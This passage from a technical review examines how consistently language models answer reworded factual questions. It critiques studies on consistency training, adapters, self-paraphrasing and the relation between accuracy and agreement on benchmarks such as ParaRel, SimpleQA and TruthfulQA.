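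An agent with high prompt robustness can have low outcome consistency, and vice versa. One GAIA agent with 34.4% accuracy has a perfect prompt robustness score but an outcome consistency of 0.58, the lowest of all. Its average accuracy holds up when the tasks are reworded, but it often succeeds on a task in one run and fails in another with the same wording. The least accurate agent has the lowest prompt robustness score and one of the highest outcome consistency scores.

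Measuring the two separately is an advantage over the design of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who mix temperature with wording. But one measure is a ratio of averages and the other is a squared score for each task, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Applying the outcome-consistency formula to the paraphrased attempts as well would show how much variation rewording adds.

### How far the two studies disagree

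Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They agree that this holds for a model that is always right, but reply that current agents are far from that. A short calculation supports them. If a model answers each question in 24 configurations and 1% of its answers are wrong, those errors can affect at most 24% of the questions, so agreement must be at least 76%. With 3% wrong answers the guaranteed minimum is 28%, and with 5% it is zero. Only near-perfect accuracy therefore guarantees high agreement. At lower accuracy, agreement depends on whether the errors fall on the same questions each time, as the two gpt-oss models show.

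Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would probably answer that real models concentrate their errors, and on IMDB they do. But no agent in Rabanser and colleagues' study exceeds 80% on either benchmark in the final results given here, so none has mastered its tasks as the nine models have mastered IMDB. The agents' low reliability is therefore compatible with the mastery argument, which does not cover tasks that a model still often fails.

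The researchers disagree more directly about what causes robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues attribute it mainly to competence at a particular task. Rabanser and colleagues compare GAIA's three levels of difficulty and suggest that robustness may depend more on the model's architecture or training, since it doesn't change systematically as tasks get harder. But prompt robustness is an exception in their detailed results. The scores that stay steady are for tool failures and changed data formats, and most models score close to the maximum on those. The comparison therefore gives little reason to reject the view that difficulty affects robustness to rewording.

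### What the two tests can show about factual questions

Neither study uses a closed-book factual test, in which a model must answer from knowledge stored in its parameters. IMDB and BoolQ supply the text the model needs. MMLU and GPQA require stored knowledge, but they also list the possible answers, and GPQA requires a good deal of reasoning.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also reword only the prompt template, once for each dataset. They find no significant effect of the template on average accuracy in any of the six datasets, but they don't report how often individual answers changed between the two templates. A model could pass this test and still change its answers when the questions themselves are reworded.

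GAIA comes closer in one respect, because Rabanser and colleagues reword the questions themselves and the answers are short facts. But an agent that can search the web can answer without having learned the fact. When its answer changes, a different search may be the cause, as when Atlas retrieved different passages for different wordings. Like label agreement, the scores don't show changes from one wrong answer to another.

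If the mastery argument holds for facts, a model that answers about 95% of a set of factual questions correctly should give the same answer to most of them under every wording. The largest Qwen3 model's best result on TruthfulQA was 81.8%, too low to test this prediction. A fair test would need easier questions about well-known facts, which benchmark designers tend to avoid because the best models now get similar scores on them.

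## Training and prompting models to give one answer

Ordinary pretraining rewards a language model for predicting text, and any agreement among its answers to reworded questions is a by-product. Several groups have tried to train for agreement directly, and in small models this has sometimes helped more than a moderate increase in size. But such training can easily raise agreement while making the model worse, and some of the reported gains are partly due to how the tests were designed.

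### A penalty for inconsistent answers

Elazar and colleagues continued training BERT-base with an extra loss, a quantity that training is meant to reduce. This loss compares the probabilities that BERT gives to all the candidate answers under each wording. Counting how often two wordings receive different answers wouldn't show which changes to the network help, because training changes the network in tiny steps, and a tiny step usually leaves the top answer unchanged.

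They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q* over the same answers *x*, this is

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*)).

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) is 0 if *P* and *Q* are identical, and large if an answer that is likely under *P* is very unlikely under *Q*. Swapping *P* and *Q* can change the result, so the loss uses *D*(*P*‖*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*P*). Elazar and colleagues add this up over every pair of wordings, multiply the total by a weight λ, and add BERT's ordinary loss for predicting hidden words.

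The table shows the penalty for one pair of wordings in three imaginary cases.

| First wording | Second wording | Same answer? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh 70%, London 30% | Edinburgh 40%, London 60% | No | 0.38 |
| Edinburgh 51%, London 49% | Edinburgh 49%, London 51% | No | 0.002 |
| Edinburgh 95%, London 5% | Edinburgh 60%, London 40% | Yes | 0.89 |

The third pair has the largest penalty, even though the answer is Edinburgh both times. The second pair has almost no penalty, although its answers differ. The loss is therefore only a rough measure of whether the answers agree. Reducing it to zero would guarantee the same answers, but a smaller reduction could come mostly from pairs that already agreed.

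Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base on three relations from ParaRel: the original language of a work, the network that first broadcast a programme, and what something is named after. They avoided relations about places because ParaRel has many of them, and training on one might have helped with the others. They used three more relations to choose the settings and tested the model on the remaining 25, so the training included neither the tested relations nor their wordings.

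| Version of BERT-base | Single-wording accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
| Further training, ordinary loss only | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Further training, both losses | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| Further training, consistency loss only | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |
| Majority baseline | 24.4 | 100.0 | 24.4 |

Training with both losses raises agreement by 5.8 points. Further training at filling gaps in ParaRel's sentences raises it by 2.7 points on its own, and the consistency loss adds the other 3.1.

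BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base, but its agreement on the full set of 31 relations is only 2.6 points higher. BERT-base scores almost the same on the two sets of relations, so its results after extra training can be roughly compared with BERT-large's. After training with both losses, BERT-base answers more consistently than BERT-large, with higher agreement (64.0% against 61.1%) and higher strict accuracy (33.2% against 29.5%), but it gets slightly fewer facts right in LAMA's wording (47.4% against 48.1%).

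It isn't clear how far the improvement extends beyond ParaRel. Elazar and colleagues trained the more consistent BERT to answer questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and it did no better than the original BERT on reworded versions of the questions. But SQuAD provides a passage that contains the answer, so this test doesn't measure whether the model recalls stored facts more consistently.

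### Agreement as the only goal

When the model is trained without the ordinary loss, agreement reaches 80.8%, by far the highest of the trained versions, but accuracy falls to 16.9%, below that of a baseline that ignores the subject. If the model is about as accurate on the other wordings as on LAMA's, it gives the same wrong answer to both wordings in at least 64% of pairs (80.8 − 16.9). The corresponding minimum for the original BERT-base is 13%.

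The consistency loss allows this because it doesn't include the correct answer. The penalty would be zero for a model that always answered London, and also for one that answered every question correctly, as long as the probabilities stayed the same across wordings. For a network that already gives different answers to different wordings, it may well be easier to ignore part of the query than to connect each wording to the right fact.

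Elazar and colleagues describe the problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys what a network learned earlier. They suggest that the ordinary loss prevents this by requiring the model to keep predicting the hidden words correctly. Whether or not they are right, agreement alone is a poor training target, and their more useful result is the rise in strict accuracy from training with both losses.

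### New wordings of a familiar relation

In *UniArk*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) set an easier task in one respect, because they trained and tested models on the same relations. They used adapters, small layers that researchers insert into a network and train while leaving its original parameters unchanged. They trained separate adapters for each relation, using LAMA's single pattern for that relation. They then tested the models on ParaRel's wordings and on a new collection called ParaTrex, for which GPT-3.5 wrote 1,526 wordings of 40 relations.

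UniArk adds a loss and a pair of prefixes to ordinary adapter training. The loss pushes the model towards giving all the likely candidates the same probability when the query doesn't name a subject, as in "The official language of ___ is ___". The prefixes are "It is true that" and "It is false that". The model processes each query without a prefix and with each of the two, and its final answer combines the three outputs, with opposite weights for the true and false versions.

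In the table, F1 is Yang and colleagues' measure of accuracy. The last column shows how often the model answers correctly when the query leaves out the subject.

| Model | F1, LAMA's wording | Pairwise agreement, ParaRel | Correct without the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, no further training | 20.7 | 46.6 | 4.2 |
| BERT-large, adapters | 32.1 | 65.2 | 12.8 |
| BERT-large, UniArk | 32.1 | 71.3 | 0.0 |
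| RoBERTa-large, no further training | 12.4 | 28.3 | 5.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, adapters | 29.7 | 60.4 | 16.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, UniArk | 29.3 | 63.4 | 3.7 |

Ordinary adapter training accounts for most of the improvement, even though it used only one wording per relation. This is probably partly because it teaches the model what kind of answer to give. Yang and colleagues let the models choose words that weren't sensible answers, such as "It" for an official language. Elazar and colleagues excluded such words, and BERT-large had 61.1% agreement in their test without any further training. The two studies' gains are therefore not directly comparable.

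UniArk raises BERT-large's agreement by a further 6.1 points, with no change in F1 on LAMA's wording. Some of this gain also comes from fewer non-answers. On questions about official languages, the model answered "It" in 7.4% of predictions with adapters alone, compared with 1.2% with UniArk.

Frequently guessing the answer from the relation alone would raise agreement, as it does for the majority baseline. The last column shows that adapter training makes both models better at such guessing. UniArk nearly eliminates it in BERT-large, yet agreement still rises, which suggests that guessing does not explain the gain there. The model could still favour common answers when the query names a subject, because UniArk's loss applies only when part of the query is missing.

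The prefixes contribute most to the gain. Without them, BERT-large's agreement is 66.3%, while without the loss for missing subjects it is 70.5%. (The same comparison gives 60.4% for BERT with neither addition, but several figures in that row match those for RoBERTa, so the 65.2% in the main results is probably right.)

Yang and colleagues also added a KL loss like the one for BERT-base, using one, two or five extra wordings per relation. This raised agreement only from 71.3% to 71.8–71.9%. They conclude that UniArk is as powerful as training on paraphrases. But they added the paraphrases only to UniArk, not to ordinary adapters, so the result doesn't show how well paraphrases would work on their own. It does suggest that the two methods solve much the same problem.

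Reportedly, UniArk helps both the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and the larger version of each scores higher with either kind of training. Size and training for consistency therefore seem complementary, at least for models this small.

### A penalty for reworded instructions

Sun and colleagues applied a similar penalty to instructions. They had GPT-4 reword instructions from the models' training collections, then penalized the KL divergence between a model's outputs under the original and reworded versions. They left the model unchanged and trained only a soft prompt, a series of vectors that the model processes like extra words before the instruction.

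The table shows accuracy on BIG-bench with instructions from the training collections and with the new ones that graduate students had written.

| Model | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 56.1 | 51.9 | 4.2 |
| Flan-T5, soft prompt and penalty | 55.9 | 53.7 | 2.2 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 47.6 | 42.9 | 4.7 |
| Alpaca, soft prompt and penalty | 47.9 | 46.6 | 1.3 |

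The penalty halves the gap for Flan-T5 and removes most of it for Alpaca, almost entirely by raising accuracy on the new instructions. Training a soft prompt on the same paraphrases without the penalty raised that accuracy by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, so the extra data alone don't explain the gains.

The 13-billion-parameter Alpaca lost almost as much accuracy on new instructions as the smaller version, but it is still the better choice for someone who mainly wants correct answers. On MMLU, it scored 47.0% with new instructions, while the smaller model scored only 41.8% even with the penalty.

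As with BERT, it was important not to damage what the model had already learned. When Sun and colleagues trained all of Flan-T5's parameters instead of a soft prompt, its BIG-bench accuracy with new instructions fell from 51.9% to 43.1%, even with the penalty. They reported only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the model also gave the same answers to individual questions more often.

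### Small models trained to check a paraphrase

*RoParQ* fine-tunes three small instruction-tuned models to paraphrase each multiple-choice question before answering, and to check that the same option is still correct. Its test uses three wordings of each question: the original, one by Gemini and one by Claude. The model answers each wording with the options in eight orders, which gives an accuracy for each wording. The study takes the standard deviation of these three accuracies, averages it over all questions, and reports the negative base-2 logarithm of that average as the score. A score of 2 means an average standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and a score of 3 means 12.5 points.

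The next table shows the published general-knowledge scores converted back into standard deviations, so lower figures mean greater consistency. The larger models, with 70, 24 and 30 billion parameters, come from the same families and have no extra training.

| Small model | Standard deviation, before / after training | Larger model | Accuracy, before / after training | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
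| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 22.0 / 16.2 | 10.7 | 78.1 / 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 15.8 / 13.8 | 11.5 | 69.7 / 73.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 13.9 / 13.2 | 11.4 | 80.2 / 82.1 | 86.6 |

*RoParQ* overstates its results on general knowledge when it describes the trained models as comparable to much larger ones. Training closes about half of the consistency gap to the larger model in the same family for Llama, slightly less than half for Mistral and about a quarter for Qwen3. For Llama and Mistral, it closes less of the accuracy gap. Qwen3 is the only small trained model that is more consistent than its larger counterpart, and only on mathematics, where it was already more consistent before the extra training.

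Llama's gain probably also looks larger than it is. The benchmark consists of questions that Llama had answered perfectly under one or two of the three wordings, but not all three. Because the questions were selected for this inconsistency, almost any change to the model or the prompt would make Llama look more consistent on them. The other two models, whose answers were not used to select the questions, improved less.

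The trained and original models also received different prompts. The trained models' prompt told them to paraphrase the question first, while the original models received a standard prompt, so the new prompt alone might produce some of the gain. Giving the original models the new prompt would test this, but the published results don't include that test.

On the mathematics questions, Llama became more consistent, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent. Training can therefore improve one measure while worsening the other, even when the training data contain the correct answers.

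### Facts stored in one wording or several

All these methods start with a pretrained model. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked at an earlier stage and asked how the wording of the pretraining text affects the facts a model can recall. This is hard to study with ordinary models, because a model that answers a question about Abraham Lincoln may have seen the same question during training. They therefore trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people:

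1. They wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, with one fact per sentence, such as birth date, birth city or employer. They chose the template for each sentence from about 50 and always kept the facts in the same order.
2. They pretrained a model on all the biographies.
3. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, for example "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
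4. They asked it the same kinds of questions about the other half.

The model could memorise the biographies word for word but answered almost none of the questions about the other half. More pretraining, different fine-tuning settings and a larger model (682 million parameters instead of 124 million) didn't help. The training text used about 50 wordings for each kind of fact, so the model saw many ways of stating a birthplace, but the text stated each person's birthplace only once.

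Accuracy improved greatly when Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies by writing several per person from different templates, shuffling the sentences, or replacing pronouns with the person's full name. To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's internal vectors. The vectors at the person's name contained nearly all the facts when the model had trained on varied biographies, but when it had trained on only one biography per person, how the facts were encoded also depended on other words in the text.

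The fixed order of the sentences explains the failure quite well. If a biography always gives the employer after the university and the major, the model can learn to predict the employer from the name, university and major together. Of these, a question contains only the name. Shuffling the sentences sometimes puts the employer soon after the name, so the model has to connect the two directly.

Two further results suggest that a real model wouldn't fail so completely on a fact it had seen in only one wording. First, varying the biographies of some people also improved accuracy on people whose biographies weren't varied. Real training text describes famous people in many ways, which may help a model recall facts about obscure ones. Second, adding the questions about half of the people to the pretraining data, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half, even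 with one biography per person. Web text contains many questions and answers of this kind.

BERT-like models did badly even with varied biographies, unless the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as the parts of a date. ParaRel's answers are single tokens and fall within this exception, so the finding doesn't conflict with BERT's results on ParaRel.

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small model to rewrite rare but important text before pretraining, and warn that fine-tuning often comes too late. The gains from consistency training are compatible with this warning, because many of ParaRel's facts probably appear in several wordings in BERT's training text. The model may therefore already have stored them in a form that further training could make easier to retrieve.

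The experiment shows that a model can complete a memorised sentence correctly and still fail on a question about the same fact, which is an extreme case of inconsistency. It includes only one question about each fact, so it doesn't measure paraphrase consistency directly. The models were also tiny by current standards, but Allen-Zhu and Li report that another group later confirmed the results on a pretrained LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, and that they found similar results in a follow-up with 20 million invented people.

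### Asking the model to paraphrase first

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can change the prompt. Faghih and colleagues tested self-paraphrasing, in which a model writes several paraphrases of a question and then gives one answer with all of them in its context. They reasoned that one of these paraphrases might help a model recall a fact that it has learned but fails to give under the original wording. Generating the paraphrases in a separate step made no meaningful difference, so they report results for a single prompt that covers both steps.

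The table shows the results on part of SimpleQA, as percentages. The last column is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

| Model | Correct, before / after | Incorrect, before / after | Not attempted, before / after | Correct when attempted, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 / 12.3 | 39.5 / 68.2 | 51.3 / 19.4 | 19 / 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 / 41.8 | 50.0 / 50.2 | 10.6 / 8.0 | 44 / 45 |
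| GPT-4o | 20.9 / 18.4 | 25.5 / 18.9 | 53.6 / 62.7 | 45 / 49 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 4.0 / 5.8 | 39.2 / 54.0 | 56.7 / 40.2 | 9 / 10 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 1.0 / 2.0 | 3.7 / 10.8 | 95.3 / 87.2 | 21 / 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 / 1.1 | 2.4 / 21.8 | 97.2 / 77.1 | 17 / 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 / 4.0 | 48.3 / 76.3 | 49.0 / 19.7 | 5 / 5 |

Self-paraphrasing mainly makes most of the models decline less often, even though the prompt tells them to say so if they don't know. The paper concludes that it improves six of the seven models because they give more correct answers, but this overstates the benefit for most of the six. GPT-3.5 gains 3.1 points in correct answers and 28.7 points in wrong ones, so only about one in ten of its additional answers is correct. For Qwen2.5, the figure is about one in thirty.

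GPT-4.1 provides the strongest evidence for the method. Its correct answers rise by 2.4 points and its wrong ones by only 0.2, which is consistent with it recovering some facts it had missed. GPT-4o is the only model that gives fewer correct answers, but it also gives fewer wrong ones, and a larger share of its attempts are right. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

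These results don't show whether self-paraphrasing makes a model more consistent, because Faghih and colleagues report one set of grades before and one after, not how often answers agree when the user rewords the question. The model could paraphrase a reworded question differently and reach a different answer. A direct test would apply the method to every wording of a question and compare the final answers.

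Another approach is to ask a question in several wordings and keep the most common answer. Faghih and colleagues' main experiment suggests how this would affect accuracy, although it counts grades instead of answers. Compared with using a single wording, taking the most common grade for each question changed the 13 models' accuracy by between −3.4 and +0.1 points on SimpleQA, and between −4.2 and +3.4 points on TruthfulQA. Voting should make the final answer depend less on any one wording, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes under most of them.

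## Why accuracy has often risen faster than agreement

Most of the models in the main comparisons had no special training for consistency. Their agreement still tended to rise with model size or more training text, but often by fewer points than their accuracy. This is partly because a model may give the same wrong answer to every wording of a question before it learns the fact, so learning it raises accuracy but not agreement.

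### Gains in seven comparisons

The table gives gains in percentage points. The first four rows come from the original ParaRel and the last three from the cleaned version.

| Comparison | Single-wording accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base to large | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| RoBERTa, base to large | 4.2 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| RoBERTa, 10 million to 1 billion training tokens | 20.7 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
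| ALBERT, base to xxlarge | 11.9 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| LLaMA, 7 to 65 billion parameters | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Atlas, base to large | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| BERT-large to LLaMA-65B | 27 | 11 | 14 |

Agreement often lags behind accuracy, but not always. It clearly lags in three of the seven comparisons, though two of those three involve LLaMA-65B and so aren't independent of each other. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* adds two more cases. From the smallest model to the largest, with solved examples in the prompt, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and agreement by 2.8 for Llama 2, while accuracy rose by 8.9 points and agreement by 5.8 for Llama 3.

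In three of the four comparisons where agreement kept up with accuracy, accuracy rose by only one to four points, so a lag would be hard to see. The Atlas figures are rounded to whole percentages, so its accuracy gain could be anything from 0 to 2 points. The only large accuracy gain that agreement matched came from training RoBERTa on more text, and that result depends on the starting point. Starting from the model trained on one million tokens, accuracy rises by 26.8 points and agreement by only 13.5, because that model, which is much smaller, gave the same answer to reworded questions more often than the next two models did.

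The last row covers the longest period of progress, but BERT-large and LLaMA-65B differ in much more than size. Hagström and colleagues point out that cloze queries suit masked models better and that LLaMA's training text is less unified than Wikipedia. Both differences could have lowered LLaMA's accuracy as well as its agreement.

### Repeated wrong answers

Suppose a model is asked where Anne Redpath died, in several different wordings, and always answers London. If it then learns that she died in Edinburgh and always answers correctly, its accuracy on that question rises from 0 to 100%, but its agreement stays at 100%. If it had first named a different wrong city for each wording, its agreement would also have risen from 0 to 100%. The more often a model's wrong answers already matched, the less its agreement rises when it learns the right one.

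On ParaRel, Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large gives the same answer to 48.1% of pairs of wordings even on facts it never gets right. If it learned to give the correct answer for some of these facts under every wording, each percentage point gained in accuracy would raise agreement by only about 0.52 points (1 − 0.481). For agreement to rise as fast as accuracy, the model would also have to answer other questions more consistently.

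Faghih and colleagues' mathematics results provide a check on this explanation, because the researchers measured agreement on the same answers both by grade and by number. On GSM8K, average accuracy across wordings rises 31 points, from 58.3% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 88.9% for the largest. Agreement on the number also rises 31 points, from 58% to 89%. Agreement on the grade rises only 14 points, from 77% to 91%, because the smallest model gives many wrong answers, and these count as agreeing with each other even when the numbers differ.

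Accuracy can't keep rising faster than agreement indefinitely, because a model that answered every wording of every question correctly would score 100% on both. On the cleaned ParaRel, BERT-large's agreement is 12 points higher than its accuracy (60% against 48%), but LLaMA-65B's is 4 points lower (71% against 75%). To reach perfect scores, LLaMA-65B would need 25 more points of accuracy and 29 more of agreement. If models continue to improve on this test until they master it, agreement must at some point rise faster than accuracy.

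### From unknown to known facts

The results for BERT-large can be used to estimate how much agreement should rise if a model simply learns more facts. Call a fact known if the model gets it right under at least one wording, and unknown if it never does. BERT-large knows 65.7% of the facts. Its agreement is 65.2% on known facts and 48.1% on unknown ones, and its accuracy in LAMA's wording happens to be 48.1% too. The estimate takes four steps:

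1. LAMA's wording is one of those tested, so every fact that BERT-large gets right in that wording is a known fact. The chance that it gets a known fact right in LAMA's wording is therefore 0.481 ÷ 0.657 = 0.732.
2. Moving one fact from unknown to known raises its expected accuracy from 0 to 0.732.
3. The same move raises its expected agreement by 0.652 − 0.481 = 0.171.
4. Each point of accuracy should therefore bring 0.171 ÷ 0.732 = 0.23 points of agreement.

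Between BERT-large and LLaMA-65B, accuracy rose by 27 points and agreement by 11, or 0.41 points of agreement per point of accuracy (0.36 to 0.46 allowing for rounding). The estimate predicts a gain in agreement of only about 6 points. LLaMA-65B has therefore probably learned more facts than BERT-large and is also more consistent when asked about the facts it has learned.

A simpler comparison also points to this conclusion. If every fact in the test counted as known for BERT-large, and its agreement on known facts stayed the same, its overall agreement would be 65.2%. LLaMA-65B's overall agreement is 71%, and Hagström and colleagues report that its agreement on known facts is 73%.

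The estimate assumes that newly learned facts resemble those BERT-large already knew. They are probably harder, in which case learning them would raise agreement less and greater consistency would explain more of the gain. The estimate also treats averages over relations as if they came from one large pool of facts. Combining BERT-large's figures this way gives 59.3% overall agreement, compared with the published 61.1%, so an error of a point or two is quite possible. Finally, the estimate combines results from the original and cleaned versions of ParaRel, though BERT-large scores almost the same on both.

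The division into known and unknown facts is also crude. Hagström and colleagues warn that, when a model chooses from a list, a right answer under some wordings isn't a clean test of whether the model stores the fact. With eight or nine wordings per relation, some facts count as "known" only because the model guessed right.

The same division helps explain why agreement lagged behind accuracy in ALBERT but not in BERT or RoBERTa. The table gives percentages for the smaller and then the larger version of each model.

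| Family | Known facts | Agreement on known facts | Agreement on unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.0 / 65.7 | 63.8 / 65.2 | 46.5 / 48.1 |
| RoBERTa | 56.2 / 60.1 | 56.3 / 60.5 | 43.9 / 46.8 |
| ALBERT | 45.8 / 58.8 | 56.3 / 57.5 | 41.4 / 40.5 |

The larger ALBERT gets many more facts right than the smaller one, but it is hardly more consistent on known facts and slightly less consistent on unknown ones. Repeating the four steps with the smaller ALBERT's figures predicts that the 11.9-point gain in accuracy would raise agreement by 2.7 points. Agreement rose by 2.3 points, so learning more facts is enough to explain the increase.

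By the same calculation, RoBERTa's agreement should have risen by less than one point, but it rose by 4.2. Most of that gain came from more consistent answers to both known and unknown facts. Agreement therefore kept pace with accuracy partly because the larger RoBERTa repeats the same wrong answer more often on unknown facts, which is of little use to anyone asking the question.

### Measures with a lower starting point

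All-wordings agreement leaves more room for improvement than pairwise agreement, because a wrong answer counts as agreement only if the model repeats it under every wording. Suppose that, for each question it can't answer, a model gives one particular wrong answer 69% of the time, independently for each wording, and never repeats any other answer. About 48% of its pairs of answers will agree, which is close to BERT-large's rate on unknown facts, but all nine answers to a question will agree only about 4% of the time.

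The table shows what happens if the model then learns to answer each wording of these questions correctly 100% or 90% of the time.

| State of the model | Average accuracy | Pairwise agreement | All-wordings agreement, nine wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the answers | 0% | 48% | 4% |
| Has learned them perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Has learned them imperfectly | 90% | about 81% | 39% |

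With perfect learning, all-wordings agreement rises by 96 points, almost as much as accuracy, while pairwise agreement rises by 52. With imperfect learning, both agreement measures rise by about 34 points, while accuracy rises by 90. So all-wordings agreement can rise about as much as accuracy only if the model gets most of its new facts right under every wording.

This helps explain why Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found no lag in agreement when they measured it across all 24 configurations, although differences in question difficulty can also produce much of that pattern. Repeated wrong answers seem to add little to their measure. In their appendix, they separate examples that a model always gets right from those it always gets wrong, because a model can fail 24 times with different wrong answers. Counting only the consistent successes gives results close to their main ones.

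Strict accuracy also starts low. In each of the three ParaRel comparisons where pairwise agreement rose less than accuracy, it also rose less than strict accuracy. From the smallest LLaMA to the largest, accuracy rose by 8 points, strict accuracy by 7 and pairwise agreement by 4.

But a model can raise its strict accuracy just by getting more facts right, even if its right answers are no more stable. On the cleaned ParaRel, BERT-large's strict accuracy is 60% of its single-wording accuracy (29 ÷ 48), and LLaMA-65B's is 57% (43 ÷ 75). By this rough measure, LLaMA-65B's right answers are no more likely than BERT-large's to stay right under every rewording. The measure may overstate BERT-large's stability, because some of its right answers could be guesses of the most common answer for a relation, which rewording wouldn't change. A model that always guessed this way would score 100% on this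 measure.

All-wordings agreement starts high when there are only a few possible grades, as it does for the Qwen3 models on TruthfulQA. The table gives their results without long reasoning, as percentages.

| Measure | 1.7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-wording accuracy | 16.9 | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| Any-wording accuracy | 37.4 | 75.5 | 38.1 |
| Strict accuracy | 7.0 | 44.1 | 37.1 |
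| Label agreement, all wordings | 60.8 | 74.2 | 13.4 |
| Label agreement, by pairs | 81 | 87 | 6 |

The smaller model answers about one question in six correctly, but two of its answers to the same question get the same grade 81% of the time, according to a formula that slightly overstates agreement. Its agreement can therefore rise by at most 19 points, while its accuracy could rise by 83. Depending on the measure, the same answers could support a claim that the larger model is much more reliable or that it is barely more consistent.

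### GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA

Two research teams tested GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, got similar numbers and drew opposite conclusions. Hua and colleagues varied the prompt template, found that 88% of 50 questions kept the same grade under all 12 templates, and concluded that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of scoring. Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, found that 82% of about 1,040 questions kept the same grade, and concluded that ordinary accuracy figures hide substantial instability.

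The two percentages are even closer when both are based on the same grades. Hua and colleagues had students mark answers only as correct or not, while Faghih and colleagues also had a "not attempted" grade. If that grade is merged with "incorrect", GPT-4.1-mini was right under every paraphrase on 8.4% of questions and under none on 77.5%, so its grade was stable on 85.9% of questions. A sample of 50 questions is too small to distinguish 88% from 85.9%, since the 95% confidence interval for the 88% runs from about 76% to 94%.

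The match is less certain because Faghih and colleagues' figures are inconsistent. As on TruthfulQA, their separate figures for questions first answered right and wrong imply that 26% of grades changed, rather than 18%. That would mean only 74% of the questions kept their grade, slightly below the confidence interval. But the 74% is based on three grades, so it isn't directly comparable with the 88% either.

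Neither study's percentage measures consistency well, because GPT-4.1-mini gets only about 16% of SimpleQA right. Most questions with stable grades are ones it never answers correctly. Of the questions it gets right under at least one paraphrase, it gets only 37% right under every paraphrase (8.4 ÷ 22.5).

The same model is right 70.6% of the time on TruthfulQA. Only 66.9% of the questions are graded the same way, correct or incorrect, under every paraphrase, so the model looks less stable than on SimpleQA. But of the questions it gets right at least once, it gets 60% right under every paraphrase, which makes its right answers more dependable there than on SimpleQA.

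Hua and colleagues make a convincing case about scoring, but their 88% for SimpleQA is weak evidence that a right answer will stay right when the question is reworded. The results from Faghih and colleagues are better evidence on whether it will, especially for questions that the model sometimes gets right.

### Possible causes

Repeated wrong answers help explain why agreement has often risen more slowly than accuracy, but they don't explain why a model gets a fact right under one wording and wrong under another. Researchers have proposed several causes of this inconsistency, some better supported than others.

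One explanation is that models aren't trained to agree with themselves. Elazar and colleagues write that "nothing in the training process explicitly targets" consistency. Their penalty for inconsistent answers added 3.1 points to BERT-base's agreement, but only 1.1 points when it covered the whole vocabulary instead of just the candidate answers. So the lack of such a penalty does cause some inconsistency in a small masked model, but seemingly only a modest amount. The idea that it also explains the lag in larger models is conjecture. Agreement can also rise a good deal without such a penalty, as it did when Atlas used retrieval.

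Another possible cause is that models learn rare facts only weakly. Larger models may learn more of the facts that appear rarely in their training text, but may easily fail to recall them when a question is reworded. If so, OpenAI's models should be less consistent on SimpleQA's obscure facts than on TruthfulQA's familiar myths. The table shows the share of questions each model gets right under every paraphrase, out of those it gets right under at least one.

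| Model | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68% | 51% |

All four models fit this prediction, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. It is easier to guess correctly on TruthfulQA, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o decline many SimpleQA questions, where a single refusal breaks a run of right answers. A better test would compare common and rare facts of the same kind. Bajpai and colleagues came closest to this and found more variation on popular questions, though their measure may explain much of that result.

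The ALBERT results give some reason to doubt that weakly learned facts explain the lag. The larger version gets 13 points more of the facts right than the smaller one, and its average agreement on the facts it gets right is slightly higher. If its answers on the extra facts were much less consistent than on the rest, that average should have fallen, unless the model had become more consistent on the others. Hagström and colleagues list the difficulty of recalling a fact as a possible confounder and leave it for future work, so the weak-learning explanation remains conjecture.

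The evidence that models are sensitive to the form of a sentence is more direct. When Atlas-base received the same passages for every wording of a query, 21% of its pairs of answers still differed, and only the wording could have caused this. Hagström and colleagues suggest that models may favor fluent text over facts, because earlier research found that they learn form and syntax faster than meaning. Their results on unidiomatic sentences fit this idea but don't test it, since the experiments didn't vary what the models had learned.

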